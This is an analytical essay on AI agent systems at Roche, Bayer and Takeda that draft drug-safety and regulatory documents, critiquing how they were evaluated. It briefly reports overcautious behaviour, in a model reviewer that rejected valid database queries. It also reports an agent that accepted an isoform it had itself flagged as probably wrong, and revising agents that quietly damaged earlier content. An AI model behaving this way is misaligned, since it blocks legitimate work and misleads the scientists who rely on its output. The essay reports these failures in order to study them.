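This argument depends on the expert reading the section before the synthesis runs, but the paper is ambiguous about when the review happens. In one place the review loop starts after the "initial report generation", and in another it starts after each section is generated. If the whole report already exists, the kidney error is also in the risk assessment, and correcting the genetics section will not remove it from there unless someone reruns the synthesis. The paper does not explain whether the system reruns it automatically.

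### Agreement between ten runs

The first evaluation tested whether TSAssistant produces the same findings each time it runs on a target. The team generated ten reports on each of 35 targets and compared the risk assessment tables in every pair of reports on the same target, or 45 pairs per target. The table has 15 fixed categories of harm, such as liver or kidney toxicity.

Claude Opus 4.6 split each table entry into single findings, each with a species, and then judged whether findings from two reports matched. A match within one species scored 1. A match between related species, such as rat and mouse, scored 0.75, and one between more distant groups, such as rat and human, scored 0.5. Each finding kept its best score. Averaging these scores over one report's findings gives precision and over the other's gives recall, and the two combine into

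F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose one report lists liver scarring in rats and raised liver enzymes in humans, and the other lists liver scarring in mice and the same enzyme rise in humans. The findings' best match scores are 0.75 and 1 in both directions, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.875. Precision and recall here measure only agreement between two reports, because neither report is treated as the correct answer. Ten reports can therefore score well while making the same mistake.

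Most categories scored above 0.75 on both measures. Toxicity to the liver, blood, lungs and gut came close to 1, while hormonal disruption, inflammatory syndrome and immune dysfunction scored lower.

The matching rules were generous, though. The judge was instructed to count "fulminant hepatic failure" as a match for "hepatotoxicity", and a grade 1 platelet shortage as a match for a grade 3–4 one. A toxicologist would care a great deal about the difference between a mild drop in platelets and a life-threatening one. The judge also had to try every rule for a match before considering a mismatch.

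The paper's breakdown of matches suggests how much this matters. About 70% of all same-species comparisons counted as matches, but only 4.5% were synonyms. The most common kind of match, at 15.7%, was between a cause and its consequence. Each category had about ten comparisons, or roughly three findings in each report. If two reports listed the same three unrelated findings, only three of the nine comparisons would match, or 33%. Findings about one organ are often related, so a higher share is natural, but 70% means that many findings had several possible partners and needed only one. The high scores are good evidence that repeated runs flag the same kinds of harm, but weaker evidence that they report the same findings.

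The method also handles contradictions poorly. The paper gives "no significant hematotoxicity" as an example of a finding that should score zero against a report of low white cells. But the extraction instructions exclude statements that no harm occurred, so this example should never reach the judge.

Zheng and colleagues used one judge model and left comparison with other models to future work. Another study gives some reason to want a human check as well. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents preserved the originals, and compared its ratings with those of programs written for each type of document. The correlation was 0.63 overall and 0.47 when the two versions were similar in length. Model judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Judging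 two short findings is an easier task, so TSAssistant's judge may well have done better.

### Grounding under three architectures

For the second evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 classified each sentence in the reports by its support. A sentence counted as supported if it had a citation, matched a tool's output, followed from earlier supported text, stated common knowledge, or relied on the agent's memory of a previous section. The other sentences were either unsupported or procedural, and the score ignores procedural ones. The evidential support rate is the share of factual sentences that are supported. For example, if a report had 100 sentences, of which ten were procedural and nine unsupported, the rate would be 81 out of 90, or 90%.

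The team compared three setups, again on 35 targets: a single agent that wrote the whole report, separate subagents, and subagents with a shared memory of earlier sections. The single agent did best on the early sections, but its rate fell to about 90% on the later ones about preclinical and clinical evidence and safety liabilities, when it was working with a long history of searches and text. Subagents start each section afresh, and those with shared memory had the highest overall rate.

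Some of the gain from memory may come from the scoring, because agents with memory can also use a summary of an earlier section to support a sentence. If the genetics section wrongly reports kidney failure in knockout mice, a later sentence that repeats the claim counts as supported and raises the score. The measure therefore cannot detect the kind of error that Zheng and colleagues use to justify reviewing sections.

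### Choosing the matching animal protein

The third evaluation compared the system with human experts. To judge whether an animal is a suitable stand-in for people, scientists need to identify its ortholog of the target, meaning the animal's counterpart of the human protein, descended from the same ancestral gene. Choosing the right one is hard because databases often hold several versions of a protein, called isoforms, and some entries are incomplete.

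TSAssistant's agent searches ortholog databases for each species. A program then discards any candidate that differs from the human protein by more than 20% in length or at more than 60% of sequence positions. If no suitable candidate remains, the agent searches for proteins similar to the human sequence. If that fails too, the agent leaves the species out and lists the databases it searched and the reason for each rejection, so the user can overrule it.

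The benchmark used 22 targets for which computational biologists at Roche had already chosen the proteins. The agent reviewed 135 sequences. It chose a protein for 124 of them, and 86 of those (69.4%) were identical to the expert's choice. Another 21 (16.9%) were at least 97% identical, a difference that is unlikely to change the conclusion. The remaining 17 (13.7%) were substantially different. The agent found no valid protein for the other 11 sequences, which was correct nine times and wrong twice.

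In both wrong rejections, the agent had used a human isoform that was much too long as its reference, so the length filter discarded the correct animal protein from each of two databases. For example, if the correct human protein has 500 amino acids but the agent picks an isoform with 700, the filter accepts only lengths from 560 to 840. It then rejects an animal protein of 495 amino acids, even though that protein is nearly as long as the correct human one.

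The filter worked as designed. Because its rules are fixed, it applied the agent's mistake consistently, and a user might take rejections from two databases as independent confirmation. The second search would not necessarily help, since it also starts from the human sequence. The list of rejection reasons might help, because an expert who sees good candidates rejected for their length could think to check the reference. Having the expert confirm the human protein before the search begins would be an earlier and easier safeguard.

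The 17 mismatches had more varied causes. In several cases, the agent correctly identified a candidate as probably the wrong isoform but accepted it anyway. A program could block some of these choices if the agent had to record its doubts in a field the program can read. In others, the experts had used specialist databases the agent could not reach, or had removed a long extra stretch from one end of a protein and searched again with the rest. Zheng and colleagues regard this last kind of work as an open problem and leave it to human reviewers.

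The TSAssistant paper does not name the model that writes the reports, so it is hard to know how well the figures apply to the models of late 2026.

### Twelve requests for revision

The fourth evaluation tested the review loop. A safety scientist wrote 12 requests, four for each of three targets, and the team applied each one to a fresh copy of the report. They then compared the section before and after, sentence by sentence. A domain expert labelled every changed sentence as beneficial, neutral or harmful. Harmful changes were those that introduced a factual error or lost correct information.

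The 12 requests changed 470 sentences, of which 72.6% were beneficial, 22.1% neutral and 5.3% harmful. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of request | Requests | Changed sentences | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 8 | 274 | 219 | 48 | 7 (2.6%) |
| Prioritization | 2 | 113 | 75 | 29 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Consistency | 1 | 63 | 30 | 24 | 9 (14.3%) |
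| Accuracy | 1 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 12 | 470 | 341 | 104 | 25 (5.3%) |

Zheng and colleagues summarize the outcome as a net improvement of 67.2%, the share of beneficial changes minus the share of harmful ones. This measure lets a good change cancel out a bad one. The consistency request had a net improvement of 33.3% but made the report worse in nine places, all of which an expert would have to find.

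The authors conclude that reconciling statements across sections is harder than adding or rearranging material. This is plausible, but the 14.3% comes from one request on one report, and another run of the same request might have done more harm or none.

Another explanation is that the agent may have lacked the evidence it needed. The target was an enzyme whose absence causes a storage disease, in which a substance builds up inside cells. The scientist asked the system to distinguish complete loss of the enzyme from partial inhibition by a drug, and to discuss the therapeutic window, the range between doses that work and doses that harm. This was partly a request for new scientific argument, and it went to the risk assessment, whose agents normally do no searches.

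The results by section support this reading. The risk assessment had nine harmful changes. If each request changed only the section it named, all nine came from the consistency request, and the other two requests about the risk assessment changed 33 sentences without harming any. On the same assumption, all nine harmful prioritization changes came from one request, which asked the system to rank the organs most vulnerable to the build-up. So 18 of the 25 harmful changes probably came from two requests about the same enzyme, and the other seven from the remaining ten requests.

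One person labelled all the changes. The authors defend this by saying the labels rest on facts anyone can check in public databases. That defense works for a misreported gene variant, but less well for a ranking. They attribute the harm in prioritization to the system demoting content that "the reviewer judged equally salient", and salience is a matter of opinion. A second toxicologist might have labelled some of those nine sentences neutral.

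The larger gap is that no test measured how many existing errors experts noticed. The scientist designed the requests to probe particular sections, and most of them asked for additional content. In one, the scientist supplied the missing fact, that knockout mice form abnormal germinal centres, where immune cells mature. The scientist never told the agent that a particular sentence was wrong. The results therefore show how the system responds to a good request, but not whether an expert reading the genetics section would spot the wrong knockout result. Roche could test this by planting known errors in some sections and counting how many its toxicologists correct before the synthesis runs. It could also time the toxicologists, since none of the four evaluations measured how long anyone spent on a report. The abstract by Zheng and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 lists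 reducing "the mechanical burden" of drafting as a goal.

### How much damage revisions can do

The refinement test's central question, whether a revision damages other parts of a document, comes from Laban and colleagues at Microsoft. They tested 19 models on long series of edits in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit came with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model might have to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back. A model that does both steps perfectly reproduces the original ledger, so any difference from the original counts as damage.

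After one edit and its reversal, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored between 94 and 97 out of 100. After 20 steps they scored between 71 and 81, an average loss of about 25%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

This 25% is not directly comparable with TSAssistant's 5.3%. Laban and colleagues scored the whole document after 20 steps, while the Roche team counted only the sentences that changed after one request. If a request changes 40 sentences in a 200-sentence report and harms two of them, the harm rate is 5% of the changes but 1% of the report. Experts using TSAssistant can also send a section back several times, and the test did not examine the effect of repeated revisions.

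Laban and colleagues found that most of the loss came from a few large failures. In the three best models, steps that lost at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of the damage, and many series contained no such step. TSAssistant's harmful changes also seem to have clustered in a few requests, though 12 requests are too few to establish a pattern. If damage is concentrated this way, an expert who has seen five clean revisions has little reason to check the sixth less carefully.

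Stronger models also tended to alter content where weaker ones deleted it. Deletions make a document shorter, but a reviewer can only catch an altered sentence by reading it closely. Edits that reorganized the whole document did worse than local ones, which fits the idea that reconciling sections is risky, but the link was weak, with correlations of about −0.08 for splitting and merging.

Microsoft's follow-up note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It also says that checks and specialized tools can reduce the damage in real products. TSAssistant has both, as well as a human reader. In the experiment, the four models that used basic tools for handling files and running code did slightly worse with them, but that setup was much simpler than Roche's.

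A closer comparison is a study of report writing, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which five AI research agents revised their own reports in response to feedback. When told to add one missing point, the agents did so in more than 90% of cases. But on average they also weakened or lost 31% of the points covered in the earlier draft. The agents ran on models that are now old, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

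With OpenAI's research agent, using a separate agent just for revisions cut the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7%, but the citations got worse by more than they had without the separate agent. In tests with several rounds of feedback, agents also undid earlier corrections. After three rounds, the report from Perplexity's agent met only 66% of all the requests made so far. An expert who corrects the knockout result could therefore find it wrong again after asking for a different change.

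TSAssistant's design should limit this kind of damage, because a request about genetics goes to the genetics agent and does not change the other sections. But the sections can then become inconsistent. If the genetics section changes and the risk assessment does not, someone has to reconcile them, and the one request that the authors classed as being about consistency had the highest rate of harm.

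Newer models may be better at leaving the rest of a document alone. In *WordEval* (2026), a November test of editing in Microsoft Word, Claude Opus 5 produced 59 valid but incorrect documents. Only four failed mainly because the model made a change in the wrong place, and one because it made a change nobody requested. More often the model edited the right object but gave it the wrong setting. These were mostly matters of formatting and structure, which a program can check. *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark of more complex document work, found that agents most often failed by accepting a result that looked right without checking what it meant.

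Experts could catch more of these errors if they saw what each revision had changed. The Roche team already produced such a comparison for its evaluation. Twelve requests changed 470 sentences, an average of about 39 per request. A toxicologist could read 39 changed sentences alongside the old version in a few minutes. Without the comparison, the toxicologist would have to reread the whole section and remember what it used to say.

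## Bayer's PRINCE: people check the question, the instructions and the sources

TSAssistant's experts correct text that agents have already written. Scientists who use PRINCE, the Preclinical Information Center at the German company Bayer, can also step in earlier, when they ask a question. PRINCE covers more than 18,000 of Bayer's own studies, mostly on toxicity, effects on vital functions, and how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs. Bayer began building it in 2020 with the software consultancy Thoughtworks, at first as a search tool with filters. Bayer added a chatbot in March 2024 and a set of agents that November, as Vieira-Vieira, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) describe in *From data silos to insights*.

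In that version, most steps ran on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the database queries. Newer models have long since replaced both. *Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a later version of PRINCE but mostly doesn't name the models.

### Clarifying the question and choosing sources

As Bayer added data from more fields of research, short questions became ambiguous. "The study" could mean a repeated-dose toxicity study, a package of heart tests, or one assay in a large table. PRINCE therefore prompts the user to specify the field or type of data before it searches. If the user has selected no data source, or several without a clear focus, a model suggests sources. The user can accept, change or override the suggestion.

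Kulkarni presents this mainly as a way to avoid wasted searches, but it can also prevent errors that would be hard to spot in the finished answer. Suppose a scientist asks whether the invented compound harmed the liver, and the model suggests only the toxicology reports. If the scientist remembers that a pharmacology study also measured liver enzymes, they can add that study in seconds.

But the clarifying question only helps if the model detects the ambiguity. Bayer tuned this step not to interrupt users when a request seems clear. If the model confidently matches an old project code to the wrong sister compound, it will probably not prompt the user to clarify.

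### Editing the prompt before drafting

When a scientist asks for a draft IND, PRINCE writes it one section at a time. A Document Planner Agent searches a library of prompts for those that fit the request and adds the project's details. The scientist can edit the resulting prompt before the system writes any text.

For example, the library's prompt for the animal studies might ask for the main findings in each species. A toxicologist could add: "Cover both the four-week and the 26-week rat study, and state whether the liver findings reversed." Adding this takes less effort than finding the omission in a finished draft, and there is no fluent text yet to make the reader less careful. But the toxicologist cannot tell from the prompt whether the model will follow the instruction or read the right table.

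Vieira-Vieira and colleagues write that this way of drafting saves time, reduces editing mistakes and helps documents meet regulatory standards. They do not compare drafts made with and without the edits or report how often users change a prompt. Kulkarni's article does not mention the Document Planner, so the current version may handle this step differently.

### How the prompt library and vocabulary differ from a schema

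Like Roche's schema library, Bayer's prompt library sets out in advance what a good document should cover. Its prompts draw on guidelines for the sections of an IND. The biggest difference is that a program can detect when a model leaves out part of a schema, because the field is empty, whereas a draft may still look complete when the model has ignored an instruction in its prompt.

Bayer's data scientists and toxicologists also helped standardize the study records by mapping variant wordings to the fixed terms of SEND, a standard format for exchanging data from animal studies. For example, one laboratory may write "oral gavage" and another "intragastric" when both mean that the animals received the drug through a stomach tube.

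Like a schema, this vocabulary restricts values, but the values describe the studies, not the answer. PRINCE turns a question about rats into a filter, "species equals rat", and searches only the reports that pass it. According to Kulkarni, such filters can cut the search from millions of passages to tens or hundreds. This makes the search faster and the results more relevant, but the filter excludes a study with a wrong or missing label before the search begins. The answer can have any layout the user asks for, and neither the 2025 paper nor Kulkarni's article describes a fixed list of fields that it must fill.

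### Automatic checks, and the reviewer that Bayer removed

Between the user's question and the answer, PRINCE relies on models to check three things:

| What the model checks | Example of a problem it should catch |
|---|---|
| Process: is the work on the right path? | The agent is about to search summaries when it needs individual results |
| Data: is the evidence sufficient and relevant? | The user asked about rats and dogs, but the passages cover only rats |
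| Draft: is the text complete and consistent? | A table has no row for the highest dose |

The process check happens in a planning step before each action. Kulkarni credits it with a "dramatic improvement" in the choice of tools but gives no figures. A Reflection Agent checks the data and can request further searches. Kulkarni first describes the draft check as something the architecture supports and later counts it among PRINCE's existing checks, so it may not be in regular use.

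When a question concerns the study records, such as which rat studies lasted 26 weeks, PRINCE uses a model to translate it into SQL, a database query language. In an earlier version, a second model reviewed each query before it ran. Bayer removed this reviewer because it sometimes rejected valid queries, which slowed the system down without improving accuracy enough to justify the delay. Kulkarni doesn't report which model the reviewer was, how many queries it rejected, or how many real errors it caught.

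Research on code review suggests that this also happens outside Bayer. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that language models often judged that correct code failed its requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that many false rejections came with confident explanations based on requirements nobody had stated.

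Even a fairly good reviewer can reject more valid queries than faulty ones if most queries are already correct. Suppose 950 of 1,000 queries are valid, and the reviewer rejects 10% of the valid ones and 80% of the faulty ones. It would reject 95 valid queries and 40 faulty ones, so about seven in ten rejections would be mistaken. A model may then rewrite queries that already worked.

In PRINCE, a validator allows only queries that read data, so the model cannot delete or change study records. If a query fails, the model uses the database's error message to correct it, with up to three attempts. But as with other tools, a query with a plausible wrong value, such as mice instead of rats, produces no error message. PRINCE returns at most 50 records per query, so if 200 studies match, an answer based on the returned list could omit 150 of them.

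PRINCE displays its intermediate steps, including the queries and tools it used, so a user could notice the wrong species or a suspiciously round total of 50 results. Most toxicologists do not read SQL, however, so the display would work better if it also showed the filters in plain words.

### From the answer back to the page

In interviews and tests, users repeatedly asked for citations within the text, and Bayer added them. A user can now hover over a sentence to see the source document, the page number and the exact quotation.

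In one published example, a user asked PRINCE whether animals in a particular study had shown several symptoms, including loose faeces. PRINCE matched this to the report's phrase "soiled anal/urogenital region". Vieira-Vieira and colleagues present the match as evidence that the chatbot understands synonyms. That is fair for its match between "fur erected" and "piloerection", which mean the same thing, but urine can also soil the anal/urogenital region. A toxicologist therefore needs the quotation, not just "loose faeces: yes", to decide whether the report supports the answer.

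This only works if users look at the quotation, and people using general chatbots seldom do. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users checked references the most, but they hovered over only about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high anyway. Toxicologists preparing a regulatory document have better reasons to check, and PRINCE shows its quotations when users hover, which people in that study did more often than clicking. Bayer has not published how often PRINCE's users look at the quotations.

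Citations can also reassure people who don't check them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were more confident in AI answers that came with sources. Those who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, although some over-reliance remained.

The form of the evidence also affects how quickly and accurately people check answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to verify AI answers about a PDF document. Retrieved passages and model-written explanations both made them faster than the PDF alone, but the explanations also made them worse at detecting wrong answers. PRINCE's exact quotations are closer to the retrieved passages, which is encouraging. The study also suggests that people may check harder questions more accurately with the whole document. One such question is whether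 a liver finding is harmful, since the answer may depend on the control group, the blood tests and the pathologist's discussion, which are often many pages apart.

In the last human step, experts review PRINCE's regulatory drafts, and qualified staff write and approve the final submissions. Kulkarni does not say what they have to check or how often they find mistakes.

### What users reported

Vieira-Vieira and colleagues, all employees of Bayer or Thoughtworks, collected feedback from 15 to 20 frequent users through interviews, usability tests and training sessions. Of these users, 75% (between 11 and 15 people) reported spending significantly less time searching for information. They rated ease of use at 4 out of 5, but the chatbot's ability to fully meet their needs at only 3.1.

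These figures measure use and satisfaction, and they date from 2025 or earlier. Because the respondents were frequent users, the sample probably left out colleagues who had tried PRINCE and given up. The time savings are still plausible for finding documents. In Thoughtworks' *Using AI to unleash the potential of preclinical data*, Verena Ziegler, who heads genetic and computational toxicology at Bayer, describes using the chatbot to find a study of DNA strand breaks in which female rats had higher exposure than males. This helped her plan a new study. A wrong search result does little harm here because the scientist will read the report anyway. Drafting is riskier, and the 3.1 score does not show whether search or drafting disappointed users.

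Bayer tests PRINCE's accuracy with questions and reference answers written by its experts. A program compares the chatbot's answers with the reference answers. Another evaluation runs daily on real requests, which have no reference answers. Among other things, it measures grounding, meaning whether the retrieved sources support the answer. That measure would not detect an answer about the wrong compound. Neither the 2025 paper nor Kulkarni's article reports scores from either evaluation.

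Neither publication reports how many errors users caught by clarifying a question, editing a prompt or following a citation. Thoughtworks' webinar page, *Accelerating preclinical drug discovery with Agentic AI*, promises study insights with 90% less manual effort, but doesn't explain how the reduction was measured or whether the error rate changed.

### Correcting the study records

Bayer's most detailed error rates concern the study records that PRINCE uses as filters. Years of moving data between systems had left some of these records incomplete or wrong, but the approved reports usually had the correct information. In a June 2026 article, Kulkarni described a plan to have a model extract the values from the reports and give each one a confidence score. High-confidence values would update the database automatically, and a person would review the rest. The article does not specify the cutoff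 or show that high-confidence values are more often correct, so a wrong value with a high score could enter the database without anyone reading it.

In October, Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) published results for the extraction itself in *From archive to resource*, a joint paper with Roche, whose team built a separate pipeline. Bayer used GPT-5.4 and a schema with 44 fields, including strain, diet and the date of the first dose. An expert filled in the same fields by hand for 205 studies, and the team refined its prompts until the results were good. It then tested the final prompts on 39 other studies.

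| Study records tested | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCE's existing records, 205 studies, 28 fields | 81.8% | 92.1% |
| After adding extracted values, same 205 studies, 28 fields | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| After adding extracted values, same 205 studies, all 44 fields | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| After adding extracted values, 39 other studies, 28 fields | 99.1% | 95.1% |

The existing records often lacked the dosing frequency, and many start dates were wrong, so filtering on either field would have missed relevant studies, whatever the chatbot did afterwards. The gains are large and mostly held up on the 39 new studies.

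However, the scoring was somewhat generous. As in Roche's evaluation of DiscoVerse, a wrong value lowered precision but not recall. A model did the scoring and counted partial matches as correct, such as "oral" for "oral gavage" and 32 days for 28.

The paper does not mention the planned confidence score. Instead, fixed rules determined whether to use the extracted value or PRINCE's existing one. The existing value took priority for 17 fields, including species, and the extracted value took priority for 11 others. The remaining 16 fields were new to PRINCE, and all their extracted values were accepted.

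One of those 16 was the method of anaesthesia. Precision for this field was 32.5%, so about two in three extracted values were wrong or had no counterpart in the expert's reference. Anaesthesia can change blood test results, and the team wanted these records partly to choose past control animals that could replace new ones. Bayer could hold this field for human review based on its own test results, without waiting for a confidence score.

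The prompt instructs the model to assume a Wistar rat if the report names no strain, or a beagle if the animal was a dog. The extracted strain then takes priority over the one already in PRINCE, so a guess could replace a correct record. Strain was wrong in one of the 39 new studies before the merge and in two afterwards, which is too few to show whether this happened. If the model left the field empty instead, PRINCE would keep the existing value.

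The people who caught errors during this work were experts preparing the test, not everyday users. Each extracted value came with a quotation, a page number and a section heading, which let the experts distinguish two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the model used a section that did not contain the answer, often because an earlier step had dropped the right page. At other times it found the right section but misread it. The team corrected the document processing or the prompts accordingly, so one expert's correction could improve extraction for every later report. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues do not report how many mistakes of each kind the experts found.

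The expert took about 25 minutes per study to fill in the fields by hand, while the pipeline took 1.6 minutes. For 18,000 studies, that would be 7,500 hours of expert work compared with 480 hours of computing. The 1.6 minutes do not include time for a person to check the extracted values.

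## AutoIND at Takeda: expert review of a finished draft

AutoIND, a system from the Japanese drug company Takeda and the software firm Weave, drafts the summaries of laboratory and animal studies that go into an IND. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut drafting time by 97%, a larger saving than Bayer's. Like Bayer's figure, this excludes the time people need to check the output. An experienced regulatory writer also reviewed the finished drafts and recorded their problems. The published evaluations of TSAssistant and PRINCE do not include such a review.

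### Two old applications, drafted again

Takeda chose two large-molecule drug INDs that its writers had prepared by hand and the FDA had cleared. It submitted the first in June 2021, with 61 study reports running to 18,870 pages, and the second in January 2024, with 58 reports running to 11,425 pages. For each, AutoIND had to write three summaries, covering pharmacology (what the drug does in the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes it) and toxicology.

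AutoIND is simpler than the pipelines at Roche and Bayer. It extracts the text from the PDF files, sorts the reports into the sections of the IND, and inserts their content into prompts that follow Takeda's style guide. The model was an October 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced. The paper describes no human step between uploading the reports and receiving the draft.

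Experts helped write the prompts. A regulatory writer and an AI engineer adjusted them using five reports from each IND, then excluded those ten reports from the quality assessment. This was sensible, but the other 109 reports came from the same two INDs and probably shared compounds, terms and house style with the ten, so a third IND would have been a harder test.

### What the scores mean

A regulatory writer with at least six years' experience scored the drafts on correctness, completeness, consistency, redundancy, conciseness, clarity and emphasis. The writer rated several sub-criteria for each quality from 0 (not present) to 3 (fully compliant with what regulators expect). The percentage for a quality is its total points divided by the maximum possible. A draft rated 2 ("acceptable") on every sub-criterion would therefore score 67%, and one rated 1 ("poor") throughout would score 33%.

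| Quality and summary | First IND | Second IND |
|---|---|---|
| All qualities, all summaries | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Correctness, each summary | above 89% | above 89% |
| Completeness, pharmacokinetics | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness, toxicology | 32% | 59% |
| Conciseness, pharmacokinetics | 30% | 66% |
| Emphasis, toxicology | 6.7% | 37% |

Overall, the drafts were slightly better than acceptable. The toxicology summary matters most for the first human dose, but the one for the first IND did worst on both completeness and emphasis. It scored below "poor" on completeness, and its 6.7% for emphasis is equivalent to one point out of 15.

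Eser and colleagues take the overall scores to mean that 10–25% of the content needed revision, but a rubric score does not measure a share of the text. Their own error analysis is less favorable, with 70–80% of cases needing cuts and 60–70% needing reordering.

The study also has no scores for human-written summaries to compare these with. Takeda's writers had summarized the same two INDs, but the assessor scored only AutoIND's versions. Human drafts lose marks too, perhaps for conciseness. If the assessor had scored both versions without knowing which was which, the study would have shown how far AutoIND fell short of the writers and helped keep a dislike of machine-written text from affecting the scores. A second assessor would also have helped, as the paper acknowledges, because ratings of clarity and emphasis are partly a matter of taste.

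### Wrong, missing and buried

Despite the high scores for correctness, reviewers found serious factual errors. AutoIND included dose-response relationships, in which an effect grows with the dose, where none existed. It got an onset time wrong (11 hours versus 7), reversed the direction of a change, and described adverse effects in studies that had reported none. It also assigned NOAELs to in vitro studies, which cannot have them because a NOAEL is a dose given to animals and in vitro studies use cells or tissues outside the body.

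Correctness measures whether the statements in the draft match the sources, so it is a poor measure of what the draft leaves out. Of the study summaries, 35% lacked essential design details, such as the number of animals per group, the dosing schedule and the vehicle (the liquid or other carrier that delivers the drug). Some drafts also left out drug levels in the animals' blood or the results for the control group. Without the control results, a reader cannot check a claimed dose-response relationship. For example, if three of ten rats on the top dose had swollen liver cells, the reader needs to know whether none or three of the untreated rats had them too.

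AutoIND's drafts were three to five times as long as documents written by experts. They repeated dosing details and lists of endpoints and included recipes for buffer solutions. The most common problem with emphasis was that long accounts of methods crowded out the results. AutoIND also wrote "at higher doses" where a reader would need the specific dose.

For the invented compound, such a draft might take two paragraphs to describe how the laboratory prepared the liver slides, then mention that changes occurred at higher doses. Every sentence could be true, but a toxicologist choosing blood tests for the first trial needs to know that the liver damage appeared at 50 mg/kg and not at 15, and might not learn that from a quick reading.

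Omissions and poor emphasis are harder to catch than wrong numbers, because there is no false sentence to compare with its source. Hovering over sentences to see Bayer's exact quotations would not help a reader notice a missing control group that the draft never mentions. A draft that omitted the main finding could still score 100% on a grounding measure such as TSAssistant's. The reviewer has to know what a four-week rat study should report, or go back to the study itself. To judge emphasis, the reviewer also has to decide which findings matter most for this drug.

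Software could do part of this work. Eser and colleagues suggest templates with mandatory fields. A validator could also reject any NOAEL attached to an in vitro study. A template can reserve the first paragraph for the main finding, but someone still has to decide which finding that is.

### No critical errors, by whose count?

Before scoring, the team defined a critical regulatory error as any misrepresentation or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. Its two examples were an incorrect NOAEL and the omission of the dose-formulation analysis required by good laboratory practice (GLP), the quality rules for safety studies. The results section reports a 100% omission rate for this analysis and lists the NOAELs for in vitro studies among the mistakes. Yet both the abstract and the results section report that the drafts contained no critical errors.

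The dose-formulation analysis shows whether the mixture the animals received contained the intended amount of drug. If the mixture for the 15 mg/kg group in the rat study had contained only half the intended amount, the true NOAEL would be 7.5 mg/kg, and the highest starting dose for a 60 kg volunteer would fall from about 15 mg to about 7 mg. Readers of a summary that omits the analysis cannot tell whether this happened.

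The paper does not explain the contradiction, and it lists its detailed error analyses as supplements without including them. The assessor may have reasoned that an FDA reviewer would find the analysis in the study report anyway. That would be partly right, because the agency does not rely on summaries alone. According to the FDA's *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations*, companies should submit a full tabulation of the data, down to individual animals, for each toxicology study that mainly supports the trial's safety. A NOAEL for a dish of cells is also so odd that a toxicologist would probably dismiss it. The experts thought that no single error would necessarily stop a regulator from accepting the document, but that the errors together would require expert intervention.

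Still, researchers define critical errors in advance to prevent this kind of reasoning once the results are in. The count cannot be zero under the paper's definition. A manager who reads only the abstract will see "No critical regulatory errors were detected" but not the 100% omission rate.

When a system omits the same item every time, the cause is more likely to be its prompts or document processing than random lapses by the model, so a newer model with the same prompts might omit it too. One more instruction or required field could fix the problem. Surprisingly, the omission persisted even though a regulatory writer had already adjusted the prompts using ten reports. Perhaps few of the ten were GLP toxicology studies. If so, choosing the sample reports more carefully could have exposed the problem before AutoIND drafted anything.

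Weave, which sells AutoIND, and Takeda paid for the study together. The Weave and Takeda authors own shares in their respective companies, except for the consultant who did the expert analysis, who owns shares in neither. These interests are a reason to be wary of the 97% figure and the claim of no critical errors. The 100% omission rate is easier to believe because neither company had anything to gain from publishing it.

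### The hours that the 97% leaves out

AutoIND took 3.7 hours to produce a complete first draft for the first IND and 2.6 hours for the second, including the time for file upload and text extraction. Takeda's regulatory writers estimated from experience that each draft would have taken them about 100 hours. They gave the same round number for both INDs, although the first had 65% more pages. The imprecision of this estimate hardly affects the conclusion about first drafts, because AutoIND would have cut the time by 94% even if the writers had needed only 60 hours for the first IND.

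The paper also reports a significance level of p < 0.001 for the difference in time, but this has little meaning with two INDs and an estimate on one side of the comparison. The reported rise in output from 0.2 to 12.1 pages an hour overstates the gain in speed. It is a 60-fold increase, but drafting time fell by a factor of only about 27 to 38. The rest of the increase comes from longer drafts, which the assessor counted as a fault.

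The study doesn't measure how much work remains after the first draft. Someone who writes a summary by hand gets to know the studies along the way, although they must skip most of the raw data, since 100 hours for 18,870 pages is 19 seconds a page. A person who receives an AutoIND draft starts without that knowledge and needs some of it to notice what is missing. If this person spent half an hour on each of the 61 reports, the time saved on the first IND would drop from 96% to 66%, not counting any rewriting. Eser and colleagues expect AutoIND to keep its advantage through several rounds of revision, which is plausible, but they did not time those rounds.

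No better evidence had appeared by autumn 2026. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) collected the time savings that drug companies had reported for regulatory writing up to September. Every figure came from a company that used or sold the tool, and none was backed by a concurrent control group or an independent replication.

Merck's figure is the most useful of these because it includes review. Merck reported that the hours needed to produce a fully human-reviewed first draft of a clinical study report fell from 180 to 80, and that errors fell by half. It also reported that the first draft alone could take as little as five minutes. If Merck had left out review, as Takeda and Weave did, its saving would be almost 100%. With review included, the saving is 56%, and people must account for most of the remaining 80 hours. The 56% is only a rough guide because Merck compared the new process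 with its own past performance.

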